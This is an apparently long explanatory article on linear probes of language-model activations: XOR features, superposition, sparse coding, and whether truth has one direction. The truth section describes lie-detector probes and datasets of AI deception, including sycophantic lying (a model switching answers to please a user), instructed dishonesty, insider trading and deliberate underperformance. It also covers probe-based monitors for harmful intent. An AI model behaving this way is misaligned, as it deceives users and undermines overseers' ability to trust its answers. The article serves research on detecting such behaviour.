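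Marks set out to refute a claim by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind that a language model representing two features would also represent their XOR, even without an obvious use for it. Shah had made the claim about one setting and did not expect it to hold for all features. The experiment used 1,500 statements about cities and their 1,500 negations. Marks put "Alice:" before half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" before the rest, then recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop. Each input had three features: the speaker, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true.

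Linear probes for the XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the held-out fifth of the data, even for the XOR of speaker and negation, which the model has no evident use for. Marks then subtracted the mean activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the affirmative statements. No linear probe can read negation itself after this step, but probes could still read its XOR with speaker and its XOR with truth. The results were similar when the names came at the end, and when the inputs were random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

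As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices. Probes on the shuffled network could still read the speaker and the word "not", but did no better than 75 per cent on the XOR of the two, which a linear probe can reach from those two features alone. The nearly perfect XOR probes on the original network therefore depend on something it learned. Some control accuracies were well below 50 per cent because a small balanced dataset was split in two, so if more true statements about India ended up in the training part, more false ones remained for testing. Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs to rule this out.

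Other researchers got weaker results. In one researcher's preliminary run on product reviews, using a different model, probes for the XOR of speaker and sentiment reached at most 75 per cent accuracy, although probes for the two features themselves exceeded 90 per cent. Others found that in Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, probe accuracy exceeded 75 per cent only in the last layer, and only late in the part of training they examined.

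When Marks tested transfer directly, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, even though the model represented the XORs. In terms of the derivation, s was much larger than t. The principal components also suggest this. Negation appeared along the first component and speaker along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

Transfer from affirmative to negated statements was poorer, as other research on truth directions has also found. Here the XOR of truth and negation is whether the statement names the right country. "Paris is in France" is true and not negated, while "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so in each case exactly one of "true" and "negated" holds. Predicting text requires this information, so the XOR's direction is probably strong. One could equally call truth the derived feature, since it is the XOR of negation and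 naming the right country.

### Where useless XORs could come from

If 1 and 0 stand for present and absent, then

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

A model that stores an AND along its own direction therefore makes the XOR readable too. A model could plausibly store the AND of "the first name is Michael" and "the last name is Jordan", which together identify a person. It is unlikely to store "Alice is speaking and the sentence contains *not*", but many useful features might correlate slightly with that combination, and a probe could add them up. Marks gave this explanation the most weight, but was surprised that such weak signals could yield nearly perfect accuracy.

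Interference between computations could also make the direction for a shift slightly with b. Attention heads move information between tokens, and each has a limited amount of attention to distribute. If the same head helps to write both a and b, it will write a more weakly when b is present. Neurons that take part in both computations can have a similar effect. In thousands of dimensions, even a small, systematic shift is enough to affect a probe.

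Fabien Roger tested whether XORs could arise without any learning by passing vectors of +1s and −1s through ten layers with random weights. The XORs of the inputs were readable only if each input appeared in many copies. Transformers often hold several copies of the same information, but Roger doubted that they hold enough to produce this effect.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a toy network with a single layer of 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. There were 4,950 pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron, and in the trained network every neuron contributed to every output. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, depending on whether each input excites or inhibits them. Different weighted sums of the groups' activations give the AND, the XOR or either input, although the training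 target included no XORs.

A probe needs larger weights to read the XOR. With one weight per group, the squared weights sum to about 267 for the XOR and 46 for a single input, so Newgas expects most penalties to favour the single input, though some L1 penalties are exceptions. One can also use the four groups' approximate responses to calculate how well a probe transfers. A difference-of-means probe for one input, trained while the other is off, keeps about 87 per cent of the gap between its classes when the other comes on. But the second input also raises the scores of both classes, so the old threshold barely separates them. The probe's ranking therefore transfers better than its threshold, and in this example the XOR is a smaller problem than the shift in scores.

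### Shah's reply and the evidence on strength

Shah accepted the experimental result but did not think it was cause for alarm, arguing that basic features are more salient than derived ones, meaning that activations vary more along their directions. If XORs are by-products, they should get weaker with each additional feature they combine. If they are useful, most are less useful than the basic features, so training will devote less of the network's capacity to them. In both cases a probe will put some weight on the XOR, but this needn't cause errors. For example, if s is twice t, the probe's score after b changes is still 60 per cent of what it was.

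Marks found the part about usefulness incomplete. An XOR of "Alice" and "not" doesn't seem to help with any prediction, so the model would have to compute many XORs in case it needs them, and somehow still make the basic features stronger. Shah thought larger weights for useful features would be enough, without the model tracking which features are basic.

The reply also depends on leaving the basic feature in place. Shah's claim came from work on contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method that compares two versions of each input, such as one ending in "true" and one ending in "false". The method first subtracts the mean activation of each version, which removes the direction for the ending but not its XOR with an irrelevant word such as "banana". In the derivation, this sets s to 0. The method could then learn that XOR instead of truth. Shah predicted that an ordinary supervised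 probe would have accuracy near 100 per cent after a change of b if the basic direction was intact, and near zero if it had been removed.

Later research has looked at what determines the strength of the XOR. For a simplified linear network, *How are linear representations learned?* derives the cosine between a concept's directions in two contexts at the end of training:

cosine = (1 − √(ν_in·ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in·ν_out)).

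Here ν is the strength of the XOR relative to the feature (t²/s² in the notation above), with ν_in measured in the inputs and ν_out in the training targets. If the XOR is as strong as the feature in the inputs (ν_in = 1) and ν_out is 0.04, the cosine ends at 0.67. The cosine reaches 1 if the targets do not involve the XOR. A language model's targets surely involve some XORs, as the negation example shows, but probably not "Alice" XOR "not".

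The theory also predicts that a network's nonlinear steps make the two directions less parallel. Removing these steps raised the cosine between the directions and improved the transfer of linear probes in the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3. This supports the idea that XORs arise partly as by-products of other computation.

Fine-tuning a model can also help decoders trained on its activations transfer between conditions. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave Llama and Qwen models a game in which the correct response to each nonsense word reversed whenever a hidden context changed. When a model worked out the change from one error, its activations encoded the context in a way that carried over between conditions. Fine-tuning on sequences from the game made the directions encoding the context about 33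 per cent more parallel and improved the transfer of decoders between conditions by about 13 per cent.

For image embeddings, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* argues that linear readouts can generalise to new combinations of concepts only if the embedding is a sum of components, one for each concept. Such a sum has no XOR term. In the models it examines, the components of different concepts are nearly perpendicular, which is consistent with a small t but doesn't measure it. All of these studies chose their pairs of features, so they don't show how often a random pair has a strong XOR.

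### Is this ordinary spurious correlation?

Shah also denied that the problem was new. If b is constant, a and "a XOR b" correlate perfectly in the training data, and a probe that learns both has learned a spurious correlation. Marks agreed that one could describe it this way, but saw a practical difference, because researchers can balance a dataset for punctuation or topic but can't list every logical combination of a language model's features.

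Balancing doesn't require such a list. If b is present in a fraction q of the examples in each class, the difference of means weights the XOR by (1 − 2q)t instead of t, and this weight is zero when q is one half. Varied data can balance many features at once. It also balances larger combinations, since the XOR of two features that vary evenly and independently is itself evenly split. A maximum-margin probe doesn't need an even split. In the noiseless example, it drops the XOR as soon as b is present in a few examples of both classes, provided these are as hard to classify as the rest.

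Experiments on simpler nuisances confirm that balanced data help. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and edited texts to change a nuisance but not the target. First-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative product reviews. When Klein selected training reviews so that first-person wording matched negative sentiment 90 per cent of the time, editing the wording moved the sentiment score by a median of 12 to 17 per cent of the distance between the classes. With balanced training data, the average shift was at most 8 per cent for the most accurate probes.

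These nuisances varied in all the training sets, so the experiment doesn't test Marks's case directly, but one result may involve an XOR. Klein trained probes for sentiment about service in restaurant reviews, then edited the sentiment about food. After balanced training on Qwen's activations, the median net shift was only 7 per cent of the distance between the classes, but the median size of the shifts, ignoring their sign, was 25 per cent. An XOR component would produce this pattern, because the same edit would raise the score when the service was good and lower it when it was bad. Edits that changed more than the food sentiment could also produce it, although neutral edits, which were smaller, moved the scores by only 6 per cent.

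Balancing works less well for rare features, and in superposition most features are absent from most inputs. If a feature is present in 1 per cent of the training examples, the difference of means still gives its XOR with the concept 98 per cent of the weight it would have if the feature never appeared. If many such features become common in a new domain, their XORs with the concept all reverse together, and a probe could fail even if each XOR is weak.

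## Can a linear probe read a concept when features outnumber dimensions?

A probe can also fail when every relevant feature varied in training but some combinations of features never occurred. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study such compositional shifts and argue that superposition makes linear probes especially vulnerable to them. They distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which people often conflate. A network represents features linearly if its activations are sums of feature directions. The features are linearly accessible if each feature's strength can be recovered by a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates.

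The first claim doesn't imply the second. Applied to a sum of feature directions, a probe with weights w returns

w·x = a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + a₃(w·d₃) + …

To read feature 1 exactly, the probe's weights w must have a dot product of 1 with that feature's direction d₁ and 0 with every other feature's direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) illustrate this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* with the features "cat" and "happy". The two directions may overlap, but a probe for "cat" still works perfectly if its weights are perpendicular to the "happy" direction. Such weights exist for every feature as long as the directions are linearly independent. When features outnumber dimensions, their directions can't all be linearly independent, so at least some probes must pick up interference.

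Despite interference, a linear probe can sometimes detect a concept even when a linear decoder can't recover its exact strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes the smallest case, two rarely active features stored in one dimension. If one feature makes the activation positive and the other makes it negative, a nonlinear decoder can recover both almost perfectly by treating the two signs separately. The best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. But a probe that only detects the first feature needs just a threshold somewhat above zero, and it will be right unless both features are active.

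### A straight boundary that bends

Barin-Pacela and colleagues show how a compositional shift exposes the problem with three factors squeezed into two dimensions. Each factor has a strength z between 0 and 1, and at most two are active at once. The probe should detect whether z₁ is above 0.5, which in the space of factors is a flat boundary. Suppose the three directions lie 120 degrees apart and the first is twice as long as the others:

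d₁ = (2, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activations with z₁ = 0.5 lie on a half-line that starts at (1, 0). It runs parallel to d₂ when factors 1 and 2 are active, and parallel to d₃ when factors 1 and 3 are active. Compression has bent the flat boundary into these two half-lines, and no single straight line can follow both.

If the training data contain factors 1 and 2 together, and factors 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3, only the first arm matters. The probe that fits these data perfectly extends that arm into a straight line. Written in terms of the factors, its rule is

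z₁ − 0.5·z₃ > 0.5.

This is always right in training, because z₃ is zero whenever factor 1 is active. In the new combination, z₃ lowers the score. An input with z₁ = 0.7 and z₃ = 0.8 scores 0.3, so the probe misses it. It misses half of the positives in the new combination and makes no other errors, so its accuracy there is 75 per cent. Accuracy depends on the angles. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a formula that gives 96 per cent if d₂ and d₃ each lie 95 degrees from d₁, and 64 per cent if they each lie 150 degrees from it.

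The answer can still be recovered from the missed input's activation, (1.0, −0.69). Infinitely many mixtures of all three factors would produce this point, such as strengths of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.9, but only one mixture uses at most two factors. The point lies between d₁ and d₃, so those two must be active, and two equations then give their strengths. A weighted sum can't identify the active pair because that step is nonlinear.

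Most of the loss in this example comes from the missing training data. If the training set had included all three pairs, a straight boundary halfway between the two arms would classify 94 per cent of inputs correctly in each pair that contains factor 1, and all inputs in the third pair. Compression therefore accounts for only 6 of the 25 lost percentage points. The original probe still ranks the new inputs well, with an AUROC of 0.96. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise accuracy on the new combination to 87.5 per cent but lower it on the old one.

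Compression can also cause errors without any shift. Factor 2 occurs in both training pairs, so the boundary for z₂ is bent in the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a linear probe for z₂ fits even the training data poorly.

### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features if at most k are active at once. Classical results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, show that a number of dimensions proportional to k·ln(m/k) is enough for nonlinear decoding. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues proved that the number must grow at least as fast as (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k), and that growth proportional to k²·ln m is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding and nearly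 quadruples it for linear decoding.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that when 100 of a million features are active, about 920 dimensions suffice for nonlinear recovery, while linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is between these two figures. By this calculation, a language model could store a million features that a suitable nonlinear algorithm could recover but linear probes could not.

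Both figures assume that the unknown constants in the formulas equal 1. The first is probably not far off, because in simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, nonlinear recovery started to work at about twice the number of dimensions the formula gives, which would be about 1,840 here. The second is much less certain, because the lower bound from Garg and colleagues holds only if the permitted error is above √5·k^1.5/√m. That threshold is 2.2 here, which is too large an error to be useful for features whose values range from −1 to 1. The figure of 20,000 is therefore better read as a sign of how fast the required width grows than as a minimum width.

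They also proved the same growth rate for yes-or-no features that each probe only has to classify with a threshold. Adding an activation function that preserves the order of the scores doesn't reduce that rate.

The bound concerns the worst case, which matters more to a developer with one probe. It applies when all of a million probes must be accurate for every possible set of 100 active features. The proof uses one probe that overlaps slightly, and with the same sign, with 100 other features, and an input in which exactly those 100 are active. Such an input may never occur, and a developer who wants to detect harmful intent needs only one probe to work.

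### One probe or a million

Interference between features on a typical input is easier to estimate if the feature directions are random. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. If 100 features are active at unit strength, their combined interference with a probe for another feature has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16.

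A probe that points along its feature's own direction therefore scores about 1 when the feature is present and about 0 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 0.16. With a threshold of 0.5, it is wrong only when interference exceeds 3.2 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 0.07 per cent of the time. This error rate depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the model stores.

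| Active features | Standard deviation of interference | Error rate of one probe | False alarms among a million probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 700 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% | 55,000 |

With 100 active features, a probe can easily read one concept, but reading all one million features the same way gives about 700 false positives alongside 100 true positives. Having more features than dimensions is therefore a serious obstacle to listing everything an activation contains, but a minor one for a single probe.

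This error rate can still matter for a monitor that looks for something rare. If a concept is present in 100 of a million inputs, the probe raises about 700 false alarms, so seven in eight of its alarms are wrong even though its AUROC is above 0.9999. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would leave about four false alarms and three missed cases, but only if the concept always appears at full strength. At half strength, the probe would miss it 90 per cent of the time with that threshold.

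*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves a general version of this estimate. If the feature directions are random and the active features are chosen without regard to them, a number of dimensions proportional to k·ln m is enough to make all m linear readings accurate with high probability. The quadratic growth disappears because the active features are not chosen to be the worst possible combination. For a million features with 100 active, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance that any reading fails, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. This bound is cautious, but the table also shows that 4,096 dimensions are too few for a million simultaneous readings at a threshold of 0.5.

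### When interference is not random

Features of real text are correlated, and networks apparently don't store them in random directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur in Wikipedia passages, with 10,000 possible words and far fewer dimensions. Words that often occur together got overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". If interference were only harmful, the networks should have kept the directions of all words as far apart as possible. The overlap was most pronounced with few dimensions or with a penalty on large weights. Under these conditions, the networks also formed clusters of related words and a circle of months, which resemble structures found in language models.

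This kind of overlap makes a concept easier to read as long as the concept appears with the features that usually accompany it. Prieto and colleagues note that interference aligns less well with the signal when features correlate differently in the test data.

As a rough example, suppose 20 features that usually accompany a concept each overlap with its direction by 0.05, about three times the typical overlap between random directions. Together they add 1.0 to the score of a probe along that direction, as much as the concept itself does. If the signs of the overlaps were random, the 20 contributions would mostly cancel and typically add up to only about 0.22. When the features and the concept always occur together in the training data, the extra 1.0 widens the gap between the classes. But an input that contains all 20 features without the concept gets the same score as one that contains the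 concept alone.

Logistic regression can learn a direction that reduces interference from the features that usually accompany the concept, but only if the training data include enough cases where those features occur without it. If the interference were random, it would come about equally from all directions, and changing the probe's direction would barely reduce it. The calculation that assumes random interference is therefore too pessimistic when a probe can exploit familiar combinations of features, and too optimistic when those features stop occurring together. Vompa's example of an unusual combination is "Christmas in July", which a decoder has to recognise without help from the words that normally surround Christmas.

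Overlap may cause trouble for the language model as well. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the directions of individual concepts and used the angles between them to predict which combinations a model would get wrong, without running the model on those combinations. Models were more reliable at multi-step questions and at recalling facts in different languages when the concepts' directions were nearly perpendicular. Errors in a model's answers don't show that a probe would fail on the same inputs, but the angles take little compute to measure and might also help developers choose which untested combinations to try on a probe first.

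### Decoding each activation separately

The alternative that Barin-Pacela and colleagues propose is sparse coding, which replaces the weighted sum with a search. It starts from a dictionary D, a matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and looks for the list of strengths h that minimises

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term measures how badly the chosen features reconstruct the activation. The second is an L1 penalty on the feature strengths, scaled by a constant λ, and it favours solutions with few active features. The FISTA algorithm minimises the sum of these terms iteratively, usually starting with all strengths at zero. At each step, it adjusts the strengths together to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks each one towards zero, setting small ones to exactly zero. A simple classifier can then use the recovered strengths in place of the raw activation.

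FISTA runs this search separately for each activation. A sparse autoencoder instead estimates the strengths in a single pass, using an encoder fitted to the combinations in its training data. If the dictionary is right, the search result doesn't depend on which combinations occurred in training.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this in simulations with 50 to 10,000 factors, typically ten of them active, compressed by a random matrix. The label was again whether factor 1 exceeded 0.5. Factor 1 occurred only with factors from the first half of the list in training, and only with factors from the second half in the test. Sparse coding with the true dictionary, followed by logistic regression, was about 0.97 accurate on the new combinations, however many factors there were. With a dictionary learned from the activations, accuracy was 0.92 for up to 500 factors, compared with 0.83 for a linear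 probe. In a separate run with 100 factors in 47 dimensions, these two methods scored 0.88 and 0.68 respectively.

The perfect dictionary shows that the compressed activations contained nearly all the information needed. It is less clear how much of the linear probe's deficit is due to superposition, because the split also creates an ordinary spurious correlation. In training, any active factor from the second half of the list guarantees that factor 1 is absent. A classifier can learn to treat those factors as evidence against factor 1 even when it receives every factor's strength separately. That may be why accuracy is only 0.97 with the perfect dictionary.

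As in the three-factor example, the linear readout ranked the new combinations better than its accuracy suggests. A version trained on the true strength of factor 1 kept an AUROC of about 0.93 on them as the number of factors grew. Meanwhile, the average correlation between linear readouts and the true factors fell to 0.07 across all factors, so one factor can remain readable when most others are not.

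### Why learned dictionaries fail at scale

Nobody knows the true dictionary of directions in a language model, so sparse coding depends on how well it can learn one. The learning procedure alternates between estimating the factor strengths with the current directions and updating the directions to reconstruct the activations better. The learned directions had a cosine above 0.9 with the true ones when there were 100 factors, but about 0.25 when there were 5,000. At the largest sizes, sparse coding did worse than the linear probe.

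The directions learned by SAEs were also badly wrong at that size, and running FISTA on an SAE's dictionary did not consistently improve accuracy. This reverses the conclusion in the abstract of the conference version, where Barin-Pacela and colleagues blamed the SAE's single-pass encoder and reported that searching separately for each input helped substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. In the revised text, they identify the dictionary as the bottleneck.

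A shortage of data may explain part of the collapse. The simulations that varied the number of factors used 5,000 training examples. With ten of 10,000 factors active in each example, each factor appears only about five times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested larger training sets and found that about 1,000 examples were enough to learn an accurate dictionary, but only for 100 factors.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used a million examples with about 60 active features each, so even with 12,288 features, each appeared about 5,000 times on average. Their improved form of sparse coding recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in 768 dimensions at every dictionary size they tried. Unlike the standard form, it estimates the strengths of the active features again after selecting them, this time without the sparsity penalty, which makes the first estimates too small. It also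 discourages features that are active together from having nearly the same direction.

More data alone would not have been enough, because on the same million examples a common type of SAE learned directions with an average cosine of only 0.18 to the true ones at the largest size. The collapse is therefore avoidable in principle, at least for simulated activations that are sparse sums of fixed directions. Real activations may not have this structure. On four small language and vision models, the dictionaries that Choi and colleagues learned from different random seeds agreed more on average than SAE dictionaries did, but less than in the simulations.

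### Small gains on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on real activations, using eight text classification datasets for tasks such as identifying a person's profession, a review's sentiment or a programming language. In both models tested, sparse coding with a learned dictionary had a mean accuracy 0.17 percentage points higher than a linear probe on the raw activations. The scores were 92.38 and 92.21 per cent on Pythia-70M, and 95.79 and 95.62 per cent on Gemma-2-2B, where the dictionary had 16,384 directions and sparse coding did better on six of the eight datasets. For Pythia, the gain is about as large as the reported variation in the linear probe's score.

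FISTA needed much more computation for these small gains, running 200 iterations per activation, while a linear probe computes one weighted sum. Better dictionaries also don't necessarily lead to better classifiers. Choi and colleagues tested classifiers that use only five learned features on 113 language tasks, and those using features from their method scored AUROCs of 0.78 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on GPT-2 Small, about the same as the best SAEs.

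Barin-Pacela and colleagues made only in-distribution comparisons on language models, with no combination of concepts missing from training. Their theory predicts that a linear probe can do well under these conditions, so the results show that sparse coding is feasible on language models but not that it transfers better than a linear probe. They point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

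Researchers could, for example, benchmark linear probes by training them to detect harmful intent on harmful and harmless requests in English and harmless requests in French, then testing them on harmful requests in French. To find out why a probe failed, they would also need to train a second linear probe on data that include harmful French requests. If the second probe does well on all four combinations of language and intent, the concept was linearly accessible and the first probe lacked the right training data. If the second probe also fails, while sparse coding succeeds, superposition is the more likely cause.

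## Do language models have one truth direction or many?

Researchers have looked harder for a direction that works in every domain for truth than for any other concept. Between 2023 and 2025 they published evidence both for and against such a direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argued that the same activations contain both general and domain-specific truth directions. If so, many directions fit a truth probe's training data, but only some of them transfer to other domains.

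### From negation to two truth directions

Early truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt one of these probes, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, on activations from a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. After training on other topics, it classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated scientific statements, it was right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 53 to 60 per cent. They concluded that the probe had probably learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in other sentences.

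Marks and Tegmark found more general structure in larger models. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from statements of the form "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separated in the same direction. In both models, probes trained on these number comparisons were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a feature such as close association, which links "Beijing" with "China", can separate true from false statements, but that negating the statements reverses the feature's relationship with truth.

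Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a formula with two truth directions. They approximated the activation for a statement as

x ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P reverses under negation. True and false statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P if they are affirmative and along t_G − t_P if they are negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two components. The product τ·p shows whether a statement about a city names the right country, so t_P is the XOR direction from Marks's experiments under another name.

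In LLaMA3-8B, two principal components explained more than 60 per cent of the truth-related variation in affirmative and negated statements. One had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with t_G, and the other had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with t_P. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third large component. Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector based on t_G and tested it on the model's replies in role-playing scenarios, some of which gave it a reason to lie. The detector classified 95 per cent of the clear-cut replies correctly, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression.

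Other results suggested further truth directions. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained a second truth probe with weights perpendicular to the first, and the second probe still did better than chance. Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, and a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They attributed this to topic-specific features that correlate with truth.

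### Evidence for separate directions

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found much less transfer in probes trained to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. It tested four models on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Most probes did better than chance on other datasets, but they rarely beat a baseline that used only the scores the model gave to its answer tokens. Probes beat this baseline mainly when the training and test tasks required similar skills, such as recalling facts.

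In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues compared the directions of probes trained on different tasks, as well as their accuracy. Across seven question-answering datasets, and mainly using Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with a higher similarity transferred better. With an L1 penalty, most pairs shared less than 15 per cent of their selected coordinates. Neither a probe trained on all the other tasks together nor the best weighted sum of the other tasks' probes matched a probe trained on the target task. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found even lower similarities in five models, with at most 0.31 between the probes for any two of three question sets and mostly below 0.17.

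A low cosine between two probes is weak evidence that a model has separate representations of truth. Random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.3 indicates substantial overlap. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes had cosines this low even though they predicted the same outcome from the same activations. In Ying and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis cosine, which is weighted by the variance of the activations, predicted transfer well. The small overlap between L1 probes is also weak evidence, because L1 regularisation selects almost arbitrarily among correlated features.

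One possible reason for the poor transfer is what the labels mean. Marks and Tegmark used simple statements about facts their models had very probably learned, and excluded correct question answering from their definition of truth. If a model gives a wrong answer because it hasn't learned the right one, its activations may not represent the answer as false. A probe must then rely on signs of uncertainty or difficulty, which could easily differ between arithmetic and biology.

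The choice of layer may also hide a shared direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and later layers for reasoning tasks, and that instructions to judge correctness change both the directions and how well they transfer. Two other papers gave more support to a general direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned whether every model has a truth direction but found that truth probes generalised well, and *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) obtained good transfer by training on more than 40 datasets.

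### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues argued that failed transfer doesn't rule out a general truth direction, because a probe may have missed it. To test this, they collected five types of statements. Definitional statements are about what words mean ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ones about the world, logical ones about valid inference, and fictional ones about events in invented worlds. Ethical statements describe an action and then call it wrong or not wrong. There were about 4,000 ethical statements and about 1,200 of each other type, half true and half false.

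They added two datasets that define lying differently. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. An example counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's, and as honest if the user favoured the answer the model had already given. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then gave it true and false statements.

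| Data | What counts as a lie |
| --- | --- |
| Five types of truth | A false statement |
| Sycophantic lying | An answer that the model changed to agree with the user |
| Expectation-inverted lying | A true statement after an instruction to be dishonest |

Most of the experiments trained logistic regression probes on activations from the chat model Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the tokens of the reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 within its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five types also transferred well to the other four (for example, the AUROC from definitional to empirical statements was 0.99). They transferred to some of three existing tests of deception, which involve insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

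On the two new kinds of lying, the same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55. Probes trained on the new kinds also transferred poorly to the original five types, and the one trained on expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28, far below chance. However, a single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

The joint probe shows that one direction can separate honest from dishonest examples in all these datasets. Its training data included other examples from every test domain, so the result doesn't show that the probe transfers to new domains. It also doesn't show whether the model has one shared truth feature or whether training the probe combined several specific ones.

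### Removing a direction and looking again

To find out how many directions carry information about truth, Ying and colleagues used a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed it to remove information such as gender from the vectors that represent words. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
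2. Subtract from every activation its component along w, which gives x′ = x − (w·x)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered activations.

The old classifier now gives every example the same score, so the new one has to find a different direction, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The rounds continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier for gender from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A small nonlinear network still reached 85 per cent, because the method only removes information that a linear classifier can use.

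Ravfogel and colleagues took the many rounds INLP needed as evidence that dozens to hundreds of directions carried gender. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) showed that removing the component along the difference between class means in a single step achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. INLP can need more rounds because its classifiers also adjust their directions to reduce the effect of nuisance features, so removing those directions leaves part of the difference between the means in place.

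The earlier two-dimensional example, with one concept and one nuisance, shows how this happens. Removing the direction that logistic regression learned leaves 54 per cent of the distance between the class means, and a new probe is 63 per cent accurate, down from 95. INLP has therefore found a second direction, although the concept has only one. The effect can be much larger in real activations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' more accurate probes had cosines below 0.1 with the difference of means, so removing one of them would leave more than 99 per cent of that difference.

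Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, avoids the repeated rounds. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction if, and only if, the classes have the same mean activation. This holds for all convex loss functions, including the one used in logistic regression. The method makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

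r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

The erasure first subtracts the overall mean μ from the activation x. W then rescales and rotates the result so that activations vary equally in every direction. P picks out the component along the difference between the class means, and W⁺ converts that component back to the original coordinates. The last step subtracts the converted component from x.

With two classes, there is only one difference of means, however many features contribute to it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE therefore removes at most one direction for a binary concept, measured in the rescaled coordinates. INLP may need dozens of rounds on the same activations, so neither the number of directions LEACE removes nor the number of rounds INLP needs measures how many features carry the concept.

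*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also points out that a linear score can rank examples well even when the classes have equal means. Suppose all negative examples score 0, while nine in ten positive examples score 1 and the rest score −9. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, however, LEACE lowered the AUROC on the erased domain to about 0.5.

### General, specific and partly shared directions

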